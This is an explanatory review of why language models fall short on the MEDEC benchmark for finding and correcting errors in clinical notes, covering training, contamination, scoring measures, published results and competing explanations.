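# Why language models may underperform on tasks absent from their training text: the case of checking clinical notes for errors

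## How language models are trained and what checking a clinical note involves

Large language models are programs that produce text one piece at a time, after training on very large collections of writing. By 2023 some could beat the average human score on certain medical exams, but checking a patient's record for mistakes is a different task. In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2025) asked leading models of late 2024 to find errors planted in clinical notes, and two doctors did better than every model. The researchers suggested that the models had probably trained on very little of this kind of checking, because it is rare online and in medical textbooks.

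### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a model in two main stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In nearly every example, a language model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The training program then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. The usual penalty is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to that piece. The penalty is one bit when p is 1/2 and about ten bits when p is 1/1,000.

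Training strengthens whatever lowers the penalty on the training text, without anyone specifying which skills the model should learn. A collection with many worked sums therefore favours learning some arithmetic, and one with many medical textbooks favours learning some medicine. Training barely strengthens a skill that would improve predictions only on very rare text. As a rough illustration, the same report finds that current systems do worse in languages that are less common in their training data.

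Whether a model can use a fact may also depend on the format of the task. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 simple facts, such as capitals and company headquarters, through 105 saved stages in the training of one open model. They tested each fact in six formats, including completing a sentence, answering a question and judging a statement true or false. If the model kept each fact in one shared store, a fact it could use in one format should have been available in every other format it could already handle. In 47.9% of the fact-and-format pairs that allowed a test, the fact was not available when expected. However, facts that the model first acquired by producing them did generally carry over to other formats, and facts about capitals are very different from pharmacology. Still, a model's ability to state a medical fact is weaker evidence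 than one might think that it will notice an error about that fact in a note.

Pretraining produces a "base model", which continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. In post-training, developers make it usable by training it further on example requests with good answers, rewarding outputs that human raters prefer, and rewarding correct results on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. If a task rarely appears in pretraining text, developers can still choose to add it in post-training.

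### A clinical note and an exam vignette

A clinical note is a text by health staff about one patient's condition and care. An exam vignette is the short patient story at the head of a medical exam question. Here is one invented patient as a vignette:

> A 67-year-old man sees his physician for severe pain in his right big toe that began three days ago. He takes hydrochlorothiazide for high blood pressure. The joint at the base of the toe is red, warm and tender. Fluid from the joint contains needle-shaped, negatively birefringent crystals. The physician diagnoses gout and prescribes colchicine.

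And as a hurried doctor might record him:

> 67M. R 1st MTP pain 3/7, nil trauma. Hx HTN, on HCTZ. O/E red, warm, ++tender. Asp: neg biref xtals. Imp gout. Colch, ?stop HCTZ, r/v 1/52.

Medicine in Britain is nearly the same as elsewhere, but the notes can be written differently. Staff in British hospitals are familiar with "3/7" for three days and "1/52" for one week, which a reader elsewhere could mistake for fractions or dates.

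In *Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives*, Kugic, Martin and colleagues (2024) attribute much of this style to time pressure. Staff coin many abbreviations on the spot, and some circulate only within one institution. "MS" can stand for morphine sulfate, multiple sclerosis or mass spectrometry, and "RA" for rheumatoid arthritis, right atrium or room air. Clinicians rarely spell out a term at its first use, which textbooks normally do. The review *Extracting information from the text of electronic medical records* reports that in consultation notes, sentences with a subject are very rare and even finite verbs are uncommon. Radiologists, however, tend to write formal, complete sentences, and junior doctors may write at greater length than senior ones, according to *Design considerations for a hierarchical semantic compositional framework*.

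Public websites and textbooks contain a lot of prose like the vignette, but privacy rules keep most text like the second example off the open web.

### What error checking asks for

Error checking means deciding whether a note contains a medical error, finding the sentence that contains it, and correcting it. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) includes a three-sentence case from the MEDEC collection. An investigator is measuring enzyme activity in people from various demographic groups. One participant has raised activity of the enzyme phosphoribosyl pyrophosphate synthetase. The last sentence is "The patient has homocystinuria."

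The right response flags the text, identifies the last sentence as the error and changes the diagnosis to gout. This requires knowing that the enzyme helps the body make purines, that the body breaks purines down into uric acid, and that crystals of uric acid in the joints cause gout. Homocystinuria is an unrelated disorder in how the body handles an amino acid. The wrong sentence is grammatical and names a real disease, so the error is apparent only in light of the sentence before it. A candidate answering an exam question on the same case would need the same biochemistry, but would know where to look and might have a handful of options to choose from. A checker has no such help, and should leave a correct note unchanged.

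Mistakes in real notes seem to be common. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed patients of three US health systems who could read their own notes online. Of 22,889 people who had read at least one note, 4,830 (21.1%) reported a mistake, and 42.3% of them called it serious. The mistakes that patients rated very serious most often concerned a diagnosis, but others included a tenfold error in an infusion dose and an upcoming operation listed for the wrong eye. Only 21.7% of the invited patients responded, and nobody checked the reports against the records, so some may be disagreements rather than errors. In another survey, *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, the share was lower, at 26 of 210 patients. Bell and colleagues add that routine checks on the content of notes hardly exist.

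A checker that has only the note cannot catch some of these mistakes. One patient, a pianist, had gone to the doctor about a painful hand, but the note recorded no pain. The note may still have been consistent. Tests like MEDEC cover only errors that conflict with the rest of the note or with medical knowledge.

### Three things that training text can lack

"The models had not trained on it" can mean several things, and they have different consequences.

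The training text may lack clinical notes, a type of document full of fragments and local abbreviations. A model trained on such text might check textbook prose very well but perform poorly on "Imp gout. Colch".

The training text may instead lack the **task format**, which here means a finished text with its error marked and corrected. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, explain that a similar format, in which a mistake is immediately followed by its correction, is scarce because people who notice a mistake while writing an article delete it before they publish. Working with artificial school mathematics, they found that models pretrained on solutions with errors and immediate corrections reached higher accuracy than models pretrained on the same amount of error-free text. After pretraining on correct solutions alone, a small amount of further training was enough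 for a model to detect errors in its solution steps, but not to correct them. If medicine resembles these problems, which is far from certain, a lack of examples should limit how well models correct errors in notes more than how well they flag them.

Post-training data can also lack corrections. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on" in the data that developers use for this stage. The median example in ordinary instruction collections contained none, while the medians in two large collections of output from reasoning models (models that write out long working before they answer) were 30 and 170. Tsui was studying models' failure to correct errors in their own output, and training on just 5,306 examples of error correction removed about three quarters of this weakness. The same models did far better when the identical error was in the user's message,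 which is where a clinical note appears. The finding therefore shows how quickly training can supply a missing format, but it is weaker evidence about whether the format's absence harms note checking.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) provides the clearest medical evidence that format matters separately from knowledge. Wang and Heckel tested small models on diagnosing complex clinical cases. They then trained each model on a single example with its answer, followed by the test questions without answers, rewarding whatever response the model gave most often. One medical model's score rose from 69.4% to 86%, and two general models performed about as well as doctors. New medical knowledge can hardly explain the gains, because the training supplied only one answer. But part of the improvement may come from practice on the benchmark's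 own questions, which involves more than learning a format.

Finally, the training text may lack the **answer to the particular item**. A test is fair only if this answer is absent.

### Memorisation, generalisation and contamination

A model that gives a right answer may have stored it or worked it out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use the example of a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and gives all 31 digits. A model that later produces the digits might be repeating them or multiplying. They define *unintended memorisation* as the information a model holds about a specific dataset, and *generalisation* as the information it holds about the process that generated the data, here arithmetic.

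To separate the two they compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for the general pattern. For a text x, their estimate comes to

memorisation(x) = max(0, log₂ p_trained(x) − log₂ p_reference(x)).

Suppose the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 1/1,024 and the trained model gives it 1/2. The trained model then holds nine bits about that sentence beyond what general competence explains. If both give it 1/2, the estimate is zero, even if the trained model recites the sentence fluently. Morris and colleagues measured a memory capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in small models, the largest with about 7 million parameters. If that rate holds at larger sizes, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. The training text for one recent model of that size takes up around 7 terabytes, so most of what the model does with ordinary text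 cannot be recitation.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Test questions are a particular concern because they tend to appear online many times. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes how developers may collect a benchmark's own files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. In the gout case, a model trained on the underlying exam question and its answer could correct the last sentence without using any biochemistry.

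Training on close copies of test items also makes it hard to tell memorising from generalising. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained a model on reworded duplicates of half the items in a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the other half, whose items the model had not trained on. Accuracy did not change on a related test, but the model scored so close to chance there that the comparison is weak. Exposure to a benchmark's style can apparently raise scores on items whose answers the model never saw.

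### Sensitivity and specificity

*Sensitivity*, also known as recall, is the share of erroneous notes that the checker flags. *Specificity* is the share of correct notes that it does not flag. *Accuracy* is the share of all notes that it classifies correctly.

| Checker | Flags, of 5 notes with an error | Flags, of 5 correct notes | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
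| A | 5 | 3 | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| B | 2 | 0 | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Flags every note | 5 | 5 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Flags no note | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A and B have the same accuracy and opposite faults. The two bottom rows need no medicine at all, and both reach 50%. More generally, if a share s of the notes contain an error,

accuracy = s × sensitivity + (1 − s) × specificity.

In the MEDEC test set s is 51.3%, so flagging everything earns 51.3%, and a model that scores 55% has demonstrated very little.

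The balance of the set also obscures how much extra work false alarms create. Suppose ten in every hundred notes on a real ward contain an error. Checker A would flag all ten and 54 of the 90 correct notes, so a doctor would have to open 64 notes to find ten mistakes. Checker B would flag four notes, all correctly, and leave six errors in the records.

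## The MEDEC study and what it found

When Ben Abacha and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Washington began work on MEDEC, language models were increasingly used in medical paperwork. As far as the team knew, nobody had published a test of whether a model could check a clinical note for errors. The researchers put together 3,848 short clinical texts, each of which is either correct or contains exactly one error, and planted the errors in two different ways.

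### How the researchers built the two subsets

Most of the collection, 3,360 texts, comes from MedQA, a public set of medical board exam questions, and is called the MS subset, after Microsoft. Four annotators with medical backgrounds removed questions with a wrong answer, ambiguous wording or missing information. MedQA needs this kind of cleaning. When Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, asked a practising physician to review samples of it, some questions turned out to depend on a photograph or a heart tracing that the set does not include.

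The annotators then wrote an answer into the patient's story. One example from Ben Abacha and colleagues concerns a newborn with a swollen, tender collarbone after a long labour. The exam question has six options for the next step, including surgery, a splint and an MRI scan. The right answer is to pin the baby's sleeve to his shirt, so the correct version ends with "They pinned the left sleeve to patient's shirt to allow proper healing." An erroneous version would instead describe a wrong option, such as surgical fixation.

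The annotators also made versions with the answer in the middle of the text, and randomly chose one correct and one erroneous version of each story for the final set. In the middle version of the newborn's case, the sentence about staff pinning the sleeve comes before the one about the X-ray that confirms the diagnosis. A strict reader might object to that order, although the text is labeled "correct".

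The researchers drew the 488 texts in the UW subset at random from 17,453 real "diagnosis supports" from 2009 to 2021, held by Harborview Medical Center, UW Medical Center and the Seattle Cancer Care Alliance. A diagnosis support summarises a patient's conditions and gives the reasons for treatment, so it is probably fuller than the hurried gout note above.

Software first marked the medical terms in each note. Four medical students then added errors to 244 of the notes. For each note, a student picked a term or phrase, assigned it to an error type and replaced it with something similar but wrong. Students could invent the replacement or take it from a program that suggested related concepts without using the note. Each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, and the student had to justify it. Other software then removed identifying details, and two annotators checked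 the result.

MS errors are therefore plausible wrong answers to exam questions, and recognising them usually takes medical knowledge. UW errors conflict with the rest of the note, so a careful reader with little medical training could in principle find some by comparing passages. The subsets also differ in prose style and in whether the text is public, so a gap in scores could come from any of these differences.

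| Subset | Training texts | Validation texts | Test texts | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS | 2,189 | 574 | 597 | Public |
| UW | none | 160 | 328 | Signed data usage agreement |

The five error types are based on the most common kinds of board exam question. Of the 475 errors in the test set, 174 concern the diagnosis, 168 the next step in management, 58 the treatment, 57 the choice of drug and 18 the organism causing an infection. None of the five types obviously covers an operation listed for the wrong eye, one of the mistakes that patients reported to Bell and colleagues.

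### The task and the 2024 competition

MEDEC separately scores whether a model detects an error, finds the sentence containing it and corrects it, but the main prompt asks for all three at once. The prompt tells the model that it is a skilled doctor, that the text is correct or contains one error, and that it should check every sentence. The model must return either CORRECT or the number of the wrong sentence with a correction. A second prompt adds one worked example, in which a woman with painful hands should receive prednisone instead of methotrexate.

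The data was first used in a public competition, the MEDIQA-CORR 2024 shared task, which drew seventeen teams. *MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists five of the entries, with accuracies between 67.1% and 73.7% at flagging errors. The best of the five, MediFact, used a lightweight classifier to flag errors and a separate question-answering module to correct them. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) gives accuracies for two other entries. PromptMind, which combined several language models, scored 62.2%, and HSE NLP scored 52.2%, about what a program would score by flagging every note.

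MediFact's score of 73.7% is higher than that of any language model later tested in the MEDEC study, and higher than that of one of the two doctors. Its classifier had to learn from labelled examples, presumably MEDEC's own training texts. A small program trained on the task could apparently compete with much larger models that weren't, at least at flagging errors, but it was much worse at writing corrections.

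### Doctors and models in 2024

The final version of the study, from July 2025, covers ten language models, nearly all from 2024 or earlier. These are the main results with the first prompt:

| Checker | Accuracy at flagging errors | Accuracy at finding the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 65.9% |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 66.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 70.2% | 65.6% |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 69.1% | 59.7% |
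| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 67.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 65.8% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 58.1% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 51.7% | 46.1% |

Both doctors outscored every model, but their lead came mostly from Doctor 1's error flagging. Doctor 1 was more than nine points ahead of Claude at flagging errors, while Doctor 2 was ahead by 1.4 points. The doctors annotated 569 of the 925 test notes, whereas the models processed all of them. With a few hundred notes per doctor, chance alone can easily move a score by about two points, so Doctor 2 and Claude were effectively level. Both doctors were barely ahead of Claude at finding the sentence containing the error.

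The doctors gave the same flag to only 69.0% of the 242 notes they both read, so one of them must have been wrong on the other 31.0%. If their error rates on these notes were similar to their overall rates of 20.4% and 28.4%, then both were wrong on about (20.4 + 28.4 − 31.0) / 2 ≈ 9% of the notes. Some of those notes may contain errors that are very hard to find, and some of the labeled errors may not really be errors.

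One possible example is the note on a 50-year-old woman with heartburn, fatigue and mild anaemia. Her doctors test her stool for hidden blood, but according to the answer key they should have referred her for an endoscopy. Doctor 1 objected that she needed HPV testing after an earlier abnormal smear. Doctor 2 and Claude found no error. GPT-4 changed her pulse from 120 to 100, and o1-preview removed vitamin B12 from her treatment. None of them gave the expected answer, and it isn't obvious that the stool test is a mistake. Ben Abacha and colleagues acknowledge that medical professionals may disagree with the exam answers.

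In another case the error is clear, but Claude corrected the wrong part of the text. A 23-year-old man collapses while pitching in a baseball game. According to the text, he has aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, but no heart murmur. Both doctors and four OpenAI models changed the diagnosis to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Claude kept the diagnosis and added the murmur that usually goes with it. Claude was right that there was an error, but its correction would have put a false finding in the record.

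Claude and o1-preview reached similar accuracies but made opposite kinds of mistakes, like checkers A and B in the earlier example. Depending on the error type, o1-preview flagged 93% to 100% of the texts with errors, while Claude flagged 60% to 83%. Since o1-preview missed so few errors, most of its mistakes must have been false alarms.

Adding the worked example to the prompt did not improve flagging. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 68.0% for Claude and from 65.8% to 63.7% for GPT-4o, and barely changed for GPT-4. An example might have been expected to help if the models had simply not understood what error checking involves, though one random example is very little practice.

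### The gap between exam texts and real notes

Ben Abacha and colleagues also give results by subset for two models and both doctors:

| Checker | Flagging, MS | Flagging, UW | Sentence, MS | Sentence, UW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 72.9% | 57.6% | 68.8% | 47.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.5% | 75.0% | 63.5% | 69.5% |
| Doctor 1 | 81.3% | 76.0% | 76.7% | 41.8% |
| Doctor 2 | 68.9% | 77.2% | 64.6% | 71.3% |

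The MEDEC paper's explanation is that the models had seen little error checking in pretraining. The only result it cites as evidence is that o1-preview did much worse on the private UW notes than on the MS texts. Claude, however, scored higher on the UW notes than on the MS texts, and was about as good as either doctor at flagging errors in the UW notes.

The argument also has a gap. Error checking is the same task in both subsets, so its rarity cannot by itself explain why a model does worse on one of them. The subsets differ in whether similar documents, or the answers themselves, were available for training. A drop on the UW notes could support the claim that models lack practice with hospital prose, but it is weak evidence about their practice with error checking.

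Doctor 1's results are a further reason for caution. On the UW notes, this doctor's accuracy at finding the sentence with the error fell by 35 points, more than o1-preview's did, and unfamiliarity with clinical notes can hardly explain a doctor's drop. It may be partly due to how the students planted the errors, since a reader can notice that two passages contradict each other and still pick the wrong one as the error. But Doctor 2 had no such trouble, so this cannot fully explain the drop.

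A second, less discussed explanation from Ben Abacha and colleagues is that analysing and fixing someone else's text may be harder for a model than drafting an answer from scratch. This would apply equally to both subsets.

### Later models with the same prompt

Myles and colleagues ran ten newer models with the original prompt, three times each. These are their average accuracies at flagging errors:

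| Model | MS | UW | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 72.0% | 57.6% | 66.9% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 69.4% | 63.7% | 67.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 62.5% | 71.9% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 56.0% | 52.4% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-14B (Alibaba) | 63.5% | 55.3% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 60.2% | 53.4% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 58.5% | 53.7% | 56.8% |

Eight of the ten models did worse on the UW notes. GPT-5's scores were almost identical to o1-preview's. Claude Sonnet 4.5, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better on the UW notes, by a slightly wider margin. Three smaller Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, scored between 51% and 55% on both subsets, which is so close to chance that their accuracy had little room to fall.

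The UW test set has only 328 notes, so a difference of less than about six or seven points between the subsets could be chance. The drop is unmistakable for GPT-5, fairly clear for Qwen3-14B, and doubtful for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is probably real. The pattern that Ben Abacha and colleagues noticed recurs, but it seems to depend on the developer, even though the hospital notes should be equally unavailable to all of them.

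Surprisingly, the overall scores also did not rise with newer models. With the same prompt, GPT-5 did no better than o1-preview, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than its predecessor, although both newer models were much stronger at most other tasks. GPT-5 improved a lot, to 78.5%, when Myles and colleagues used software to rewrite its prompt. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

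### Adding examples and dividing up the work

Ahmed and colleagues tried giving models more examples. Their program converts every MEDEC training text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For each test note it finds the ten closest training texts and adds them, with their answers, to the prompt. The team compared this with randomly selected examples and with no examples at all. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, every step helped a little:

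| Examples in GPT-4.1's prompt | Accuracy at flagging errors | Accuracy at finding the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 65.7% |
| One random | 70.2% | 66.7% |
| Ten random | 71.2% | 67.0% |
| One similar | 71.7% | 68.1% |
| Ten similar | 72.9% | 70.4% |

All nine models in the study flagged errors more accurately with ten similar examples than with ten random ones, by 0.3 to 3.4 points. GPT-5 reached 74.1% and o1-mini 72.3%, both slightly above Doctor 2. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were better than both doctors at finding the sentence that contained the error.

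According to Ahmed and colleagues, similar examples also helped models interpret shorthand such as "SOB" for shortness of breath. This would matter if unfamiliar hospital prose were the main obstacle. But the examples came only from MEDEC's training texts, which are all exam vignettes and contain little shorthand. The overall figures combine both subsets, so they don't show whether the gain came from the real notes.

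A follow-up test with GPT-4.1 separates finding an error from deciding whether there is one. In the ordinary task, with ten similar examples, the model identified the right sentence in about 62% of the texts that contained an error (averaging the published figures over the five error types). When the researchers used only texts with errors, so that the model didn't have to decide whether one was present, the figure rose to 79%. The model could therefore find many of the errors it had missed in the ordinary task.

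Ma and colleagues' system, MedGuards, divides the work among several copies of a model. Two copies with different prompts decide whether the text contains an error. If they disagree, a third copy receives their reasoning and confidence scores and decides. The system repeats this procedure to locate the sentence containing the error, and one last copy writes the correction. With Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, a Chinese reasoning model, accuracy at detecting errors rose from 69.6% to 77.0%. The other five models improved by 1 to 16 points.

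The debate between copies probably contributed less than the design suggests. The two Doubao copies disagreed on 107 of the 925 test notes, and the third copy was right on 50 of them, no better than chance. Splitting the task seems to have mattered more. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 58.9% when one copy did everything, and 68.8% when one copy flagged and located the error and another wrote the correction. The full system with seven copies added only 2.5 points more.

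Ma and colleagues also found a problem with how MEDEC measures the second subtask. The original prompt requires models to give the number of the erroneous sentence. When models could instead write out the sentence, which software then matched to the closest one in the text, accuracy rose from 36% to 61% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 29% to 54% for GPT-4o-mini. Gemini's very low score in the 2024 results may therefore be due more to difficulty numbering sentences than to difficulty with medicine.

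None of these methods changed the models' weights, so the same models could do noticeably better than their original scores, whatever was or wasn't in their training text.

### Why the scores for written corrections are unreliable

It is much harder to score a written correction than a flag. Ben Abacha and colleagues averaged three automatic measures of how closely a correction resembles the reference sentence. The simplest, ROUGE-1, counts shared words. In its usual form it is

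ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the reference + words in the answer).

One MEDEC text describes a boy with repeated infections and no detectable antibodies. It wrongly gives the diagnosis as common variable immunodeficiency. The 17-word reference sentence has "Bruton agammaglobulinemia" instead, and several models answered "X-linked agammaglobulinemia", which is another name for the same disease. Claude gave that answer too, but added an explanation. If the explanation had 40 words, none of them "Bruton", the scores would be as follows:

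| Answer | Medically right? | Shared words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence, error left in | No | 15 | 0.86 |
| Sentence with "X-linked agammaglobulinemia" | Yes | 16 | 0.94 |
| The same sentence plus 40 words of explanation | Yes | 16 | 0.43 |

Leaving the error in place would score twice as high as correcting it and explaining why. The other two measures partly compare meaning, but they evidently don't solve the problem. Claude was the best model at finding errors but had the lowest average correction score, 0.28 out of 1, while o1-preview had 0.70. Doctor 1, who wrote longer corrections, got 0.45 and Doctor 2 got 0.71, so by this measure even GPT-4o-mini, at 0.53, wrote better corrections than Doctor 1.

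The final version of the study adds a measure that compares medical concepts instead of words, and Claude scores highest on it, at 0.93. But two weak systems also score higher than both doctors. Phi-3, a small model that found the right sentence in only 24% of cases, scores 0.75, and HSE NLP, the competition entry that was close to guessing at flagging errors, scores 0.78. Part of the problem is that the scores cover only texts for which both the system and the answer key have a correction, so each system is scored on a different selection of texts.

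Ma and colleagues tried to fix this by giving extra weight to key terms, because an answer that names hepatitis A where the reference names the parasite *Schistosoma mansoni* can otherwise match it almost word for word. Their measure counts only exact matches, though, so it still penalises synonyms. They also count a correct text that the system leaves unchanged as a successful correction, so their scores are not comparable with the original ones. When they asked two doctors to rate 80 corrections from 0 to 3, the doctors gave the same rating only 57.5% of the time.

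Warner and colleagues had other language models judge the answers instead of measuring word overlap. Medmarks, their collection of 30 medical benchmarks, includes MEDEC in a group of open-ended tasks. They tested twelve models on this group, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 came first and second overall. They wanted everything to be freely available, so Medmarks includes only the 597 MS texts from MEDEC's test set and cannot show how these models handle the private notes. It also packages MEDEC's 2,189 training texts for post-training, so developers can now easily train their models to check for errors, at least in exam vignettes.

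## Three explanations of the shortfall and what each predicts

Three main explanations could account for why models fall short on MEDEC. They may have had too little of the relevant text in training (the exposure explanation). They may be able to find the errors but flag too many correct notes (the threshold explanation). Or the task may be hard, and the test imperfect, whatever a model was trained on (the difficulty explanation). Which explanation is right matters in practice because a hospital can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon but can't easily give a model a million private notes.

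### The exposure explanation

Ben Abacha and colleagues give this explanation in a few sentences, and Myles and colleagues repeat it as a reason to look for cheap improvements. In full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Text in which somebody finds and corrects a medical error is rare online and in textbooks.
2. Real hospital notes are absent from training text, or nearly so.
3. Models do worse on a task when text relevant to it was rare in training.
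4. Nothing else in training makes up for the shortage.

It would follow that models check notes less well than their medical knowledge would suggest.

The claim that error checking is rare in training text is an inference. Ben Abacha and colleagues give no count of such text, and counting it would be difficult because a correction could be anything from a published erratum to a forum argument about a prescription. The claim is still plausible, since writers usually delete their mistakes before they publish.

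The claim that the training text lacks hospital notes is also mostly an inference. The MEDEC paper states that no language model had seen the UW notes, while Myles and colleagues write "almost certainly". *Almost Clinical* (2026), a study of health records written by language models, calls it "unlikely" that genuine records are in the training text. Its evidence is indirect. A professor of mental health nursing found that the models' records used suitable structure and terminology but included some wordings that staff would be unlikely to use. The models had apparently borrowed from research papers, teaching materials and psychiatrists' submissions to courts.

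In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched training text directly, which is possible for models whose developers publish it. The abbreviation "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) occurs 10,766 times in the discharge notes of MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. They estimated that it appears with this meaning in only 12 documents in Dolma, an open training collection of 4.5 terabytes. Across 100 abbreviations, frequency in the hospital notes was almost unrelated to frequency in Dolma (correlation 0.15).

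Jia and colleagues also found that models were worse at expanding rarer abbreviations. On a second set, the correlation between an abbreviation's estimated frequency in training text and models' accuracy was between 0.56 and 0.72. But rare abbreviations may also be harder to guess, and expanding "AVSS" is a much smaller task than checking a note.

Their results might also explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unlike o1-preview, did better on the UW notes than on the exam texts. The same version of Claude expanded 96% of the 100 hospital abbreviations, compared with 83% for the best of the other general models, and it was the only model to get "AVSS" right. If Claude had somehow learned hospital shorthand, hospital prose would have been less of an obstacle. But Jia and colleagues didn't test o1-preview, so we don't know whether the two models differ in this respect.

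The fourth premise is the least examined. A model might learn to check notes from corrected code or grammar exercises, or from examples that developers add in post-training. There is also no direct measure of the shortfall. Ben Abacha and colleagues cite studies in which models did well on medical exams, but they didn't give their ten models the exam questions from which the MS texts were made. If a model gets the exam question wrong, that alone could explain why it misses the error in the note.

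*Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (2026) attributes language models' invented content, omitted details and failures of clinical reasoning to the shortage of health records in pretraining text, as if this were settled.

An experiment on invented facts gives a better reason to think that missing corrections matter. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on sentences about invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and then on the same sentences with a different answer. The models began to produce the new answer, but when asked to verify a statement, they accepted both answers. The training text had included no statement that the old answer was wrong. Similarly, a model trained on few statements that a treatment is wrong for a condition might fail to flag that treatment in a clinical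 note.

This mechanism would lead to missed errors, though, while o1-preview's main fault was false alarms.

### The threshold explanation

Myles and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the original prompt, which gives models very little guidance on how much evidence they need before flagging a note. The prompt tells the model to check every sentence but doesn't explain whether a debatable choice counts as an error. It ends with a reminder that "finding and correcting the error" takes medical knowledge, which could suggest that there is an error to find. A model that follows these instructions diligently may well flag something in a note that has no errors.

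The prompt that their software wrote for GPT-5 is more explicit. It includes the statement "Acceptable practice variations are not errors" and an instruction to correct only what is clearly wrong. One of its examples concerns a wound that may have damaged a blood vessel. Doctors can reasonably order an ultrasound scan or compare blood pressure at the ankle and the arm, so a note that mentions one of these tests is not wrong for omitting the other.

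Signal detection theory makes the argument precise, by separating a checker's ability from its bias towards one answer. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, draw on it for this task. In a simple version, a model gives each note a suspicion score. The scores of correct notes form a bell curve around 0, and the scores of notes with an error form an equally wide curve around d, measured in standard deviations. The model flags every note that scores above its decision threshold, t. Then

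sensitivity = Φ(d − t) and specificity = Φ(t),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Ability is d, the distance between the curves. Changing t only trades missed errors for false alarms.

Ben Abacha and colleagues' published figures imply that o1-preview flagged 95% of the notes with an error but cleared only 38% of the correct ones. In this model, those rates correspond to d = 1.36 and t = −0.30. With a threshold of 0.68 instead, o1-preview would have classified about 75% of each group correctly, and its accuracy would have risen by almost eight points, to between the two doctors' scores.

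Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 63% and 78%, has d = 1.10. It was apparently worse than o1-preview at telling notes with errors from notes without them, and was more accurate only because its threshold was closer to the best one. These estimates are rough, since real scores may not follow bell curves, but they show how a model can have considerable ability and still score low.

Wording can change how many errors a model reports. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models essay passages with three to seven language errors each. When the prompt only asked whether there were errors, GPT-5.4 reported about seven too many on average. Yang also told the models how many errors to expect. When that number rose by four, from two below the true count to two above it, the GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors. In one passage, GPT-4o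 made one valid correction and reached the required six by adding five baseless complaints, four of them about spaces that weren't there.

Two of Yang's results fit the threshold explanation less well. The two Gemini models reported too few errors under every prompt, so not all models over-flag. Even a prompt that gave the true number of errors barely improved the corrections themselves. The prompt from Myles and colleagues contains medical hints, such as which bacterium usually infects the valves on the right side of the heart, so any improvement it brings may not come only from a change in the threshold.

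### The difficulty explanation

The second factor that Ben Abacha and colleagues mention is that fixing someone else's text may be harder than drafting a new one. This seems backwards for people, since most of us can spot a bad novel without being able to write a good one. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argues that language models differ because training directly rewards them for producing expert-like text. A model might therefore write well about a subject without the understanding that a human expert generally needs first.

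On 10 of the 13 datasets in its experiments, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat people at writing answers but did worse than them at choosing the right answer from a list. GPT-4 always chose the correct summary of an article when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were nearly right. The errors in MEDEC are also subtle by design. Both models are now old, so the gap may have narrowed.

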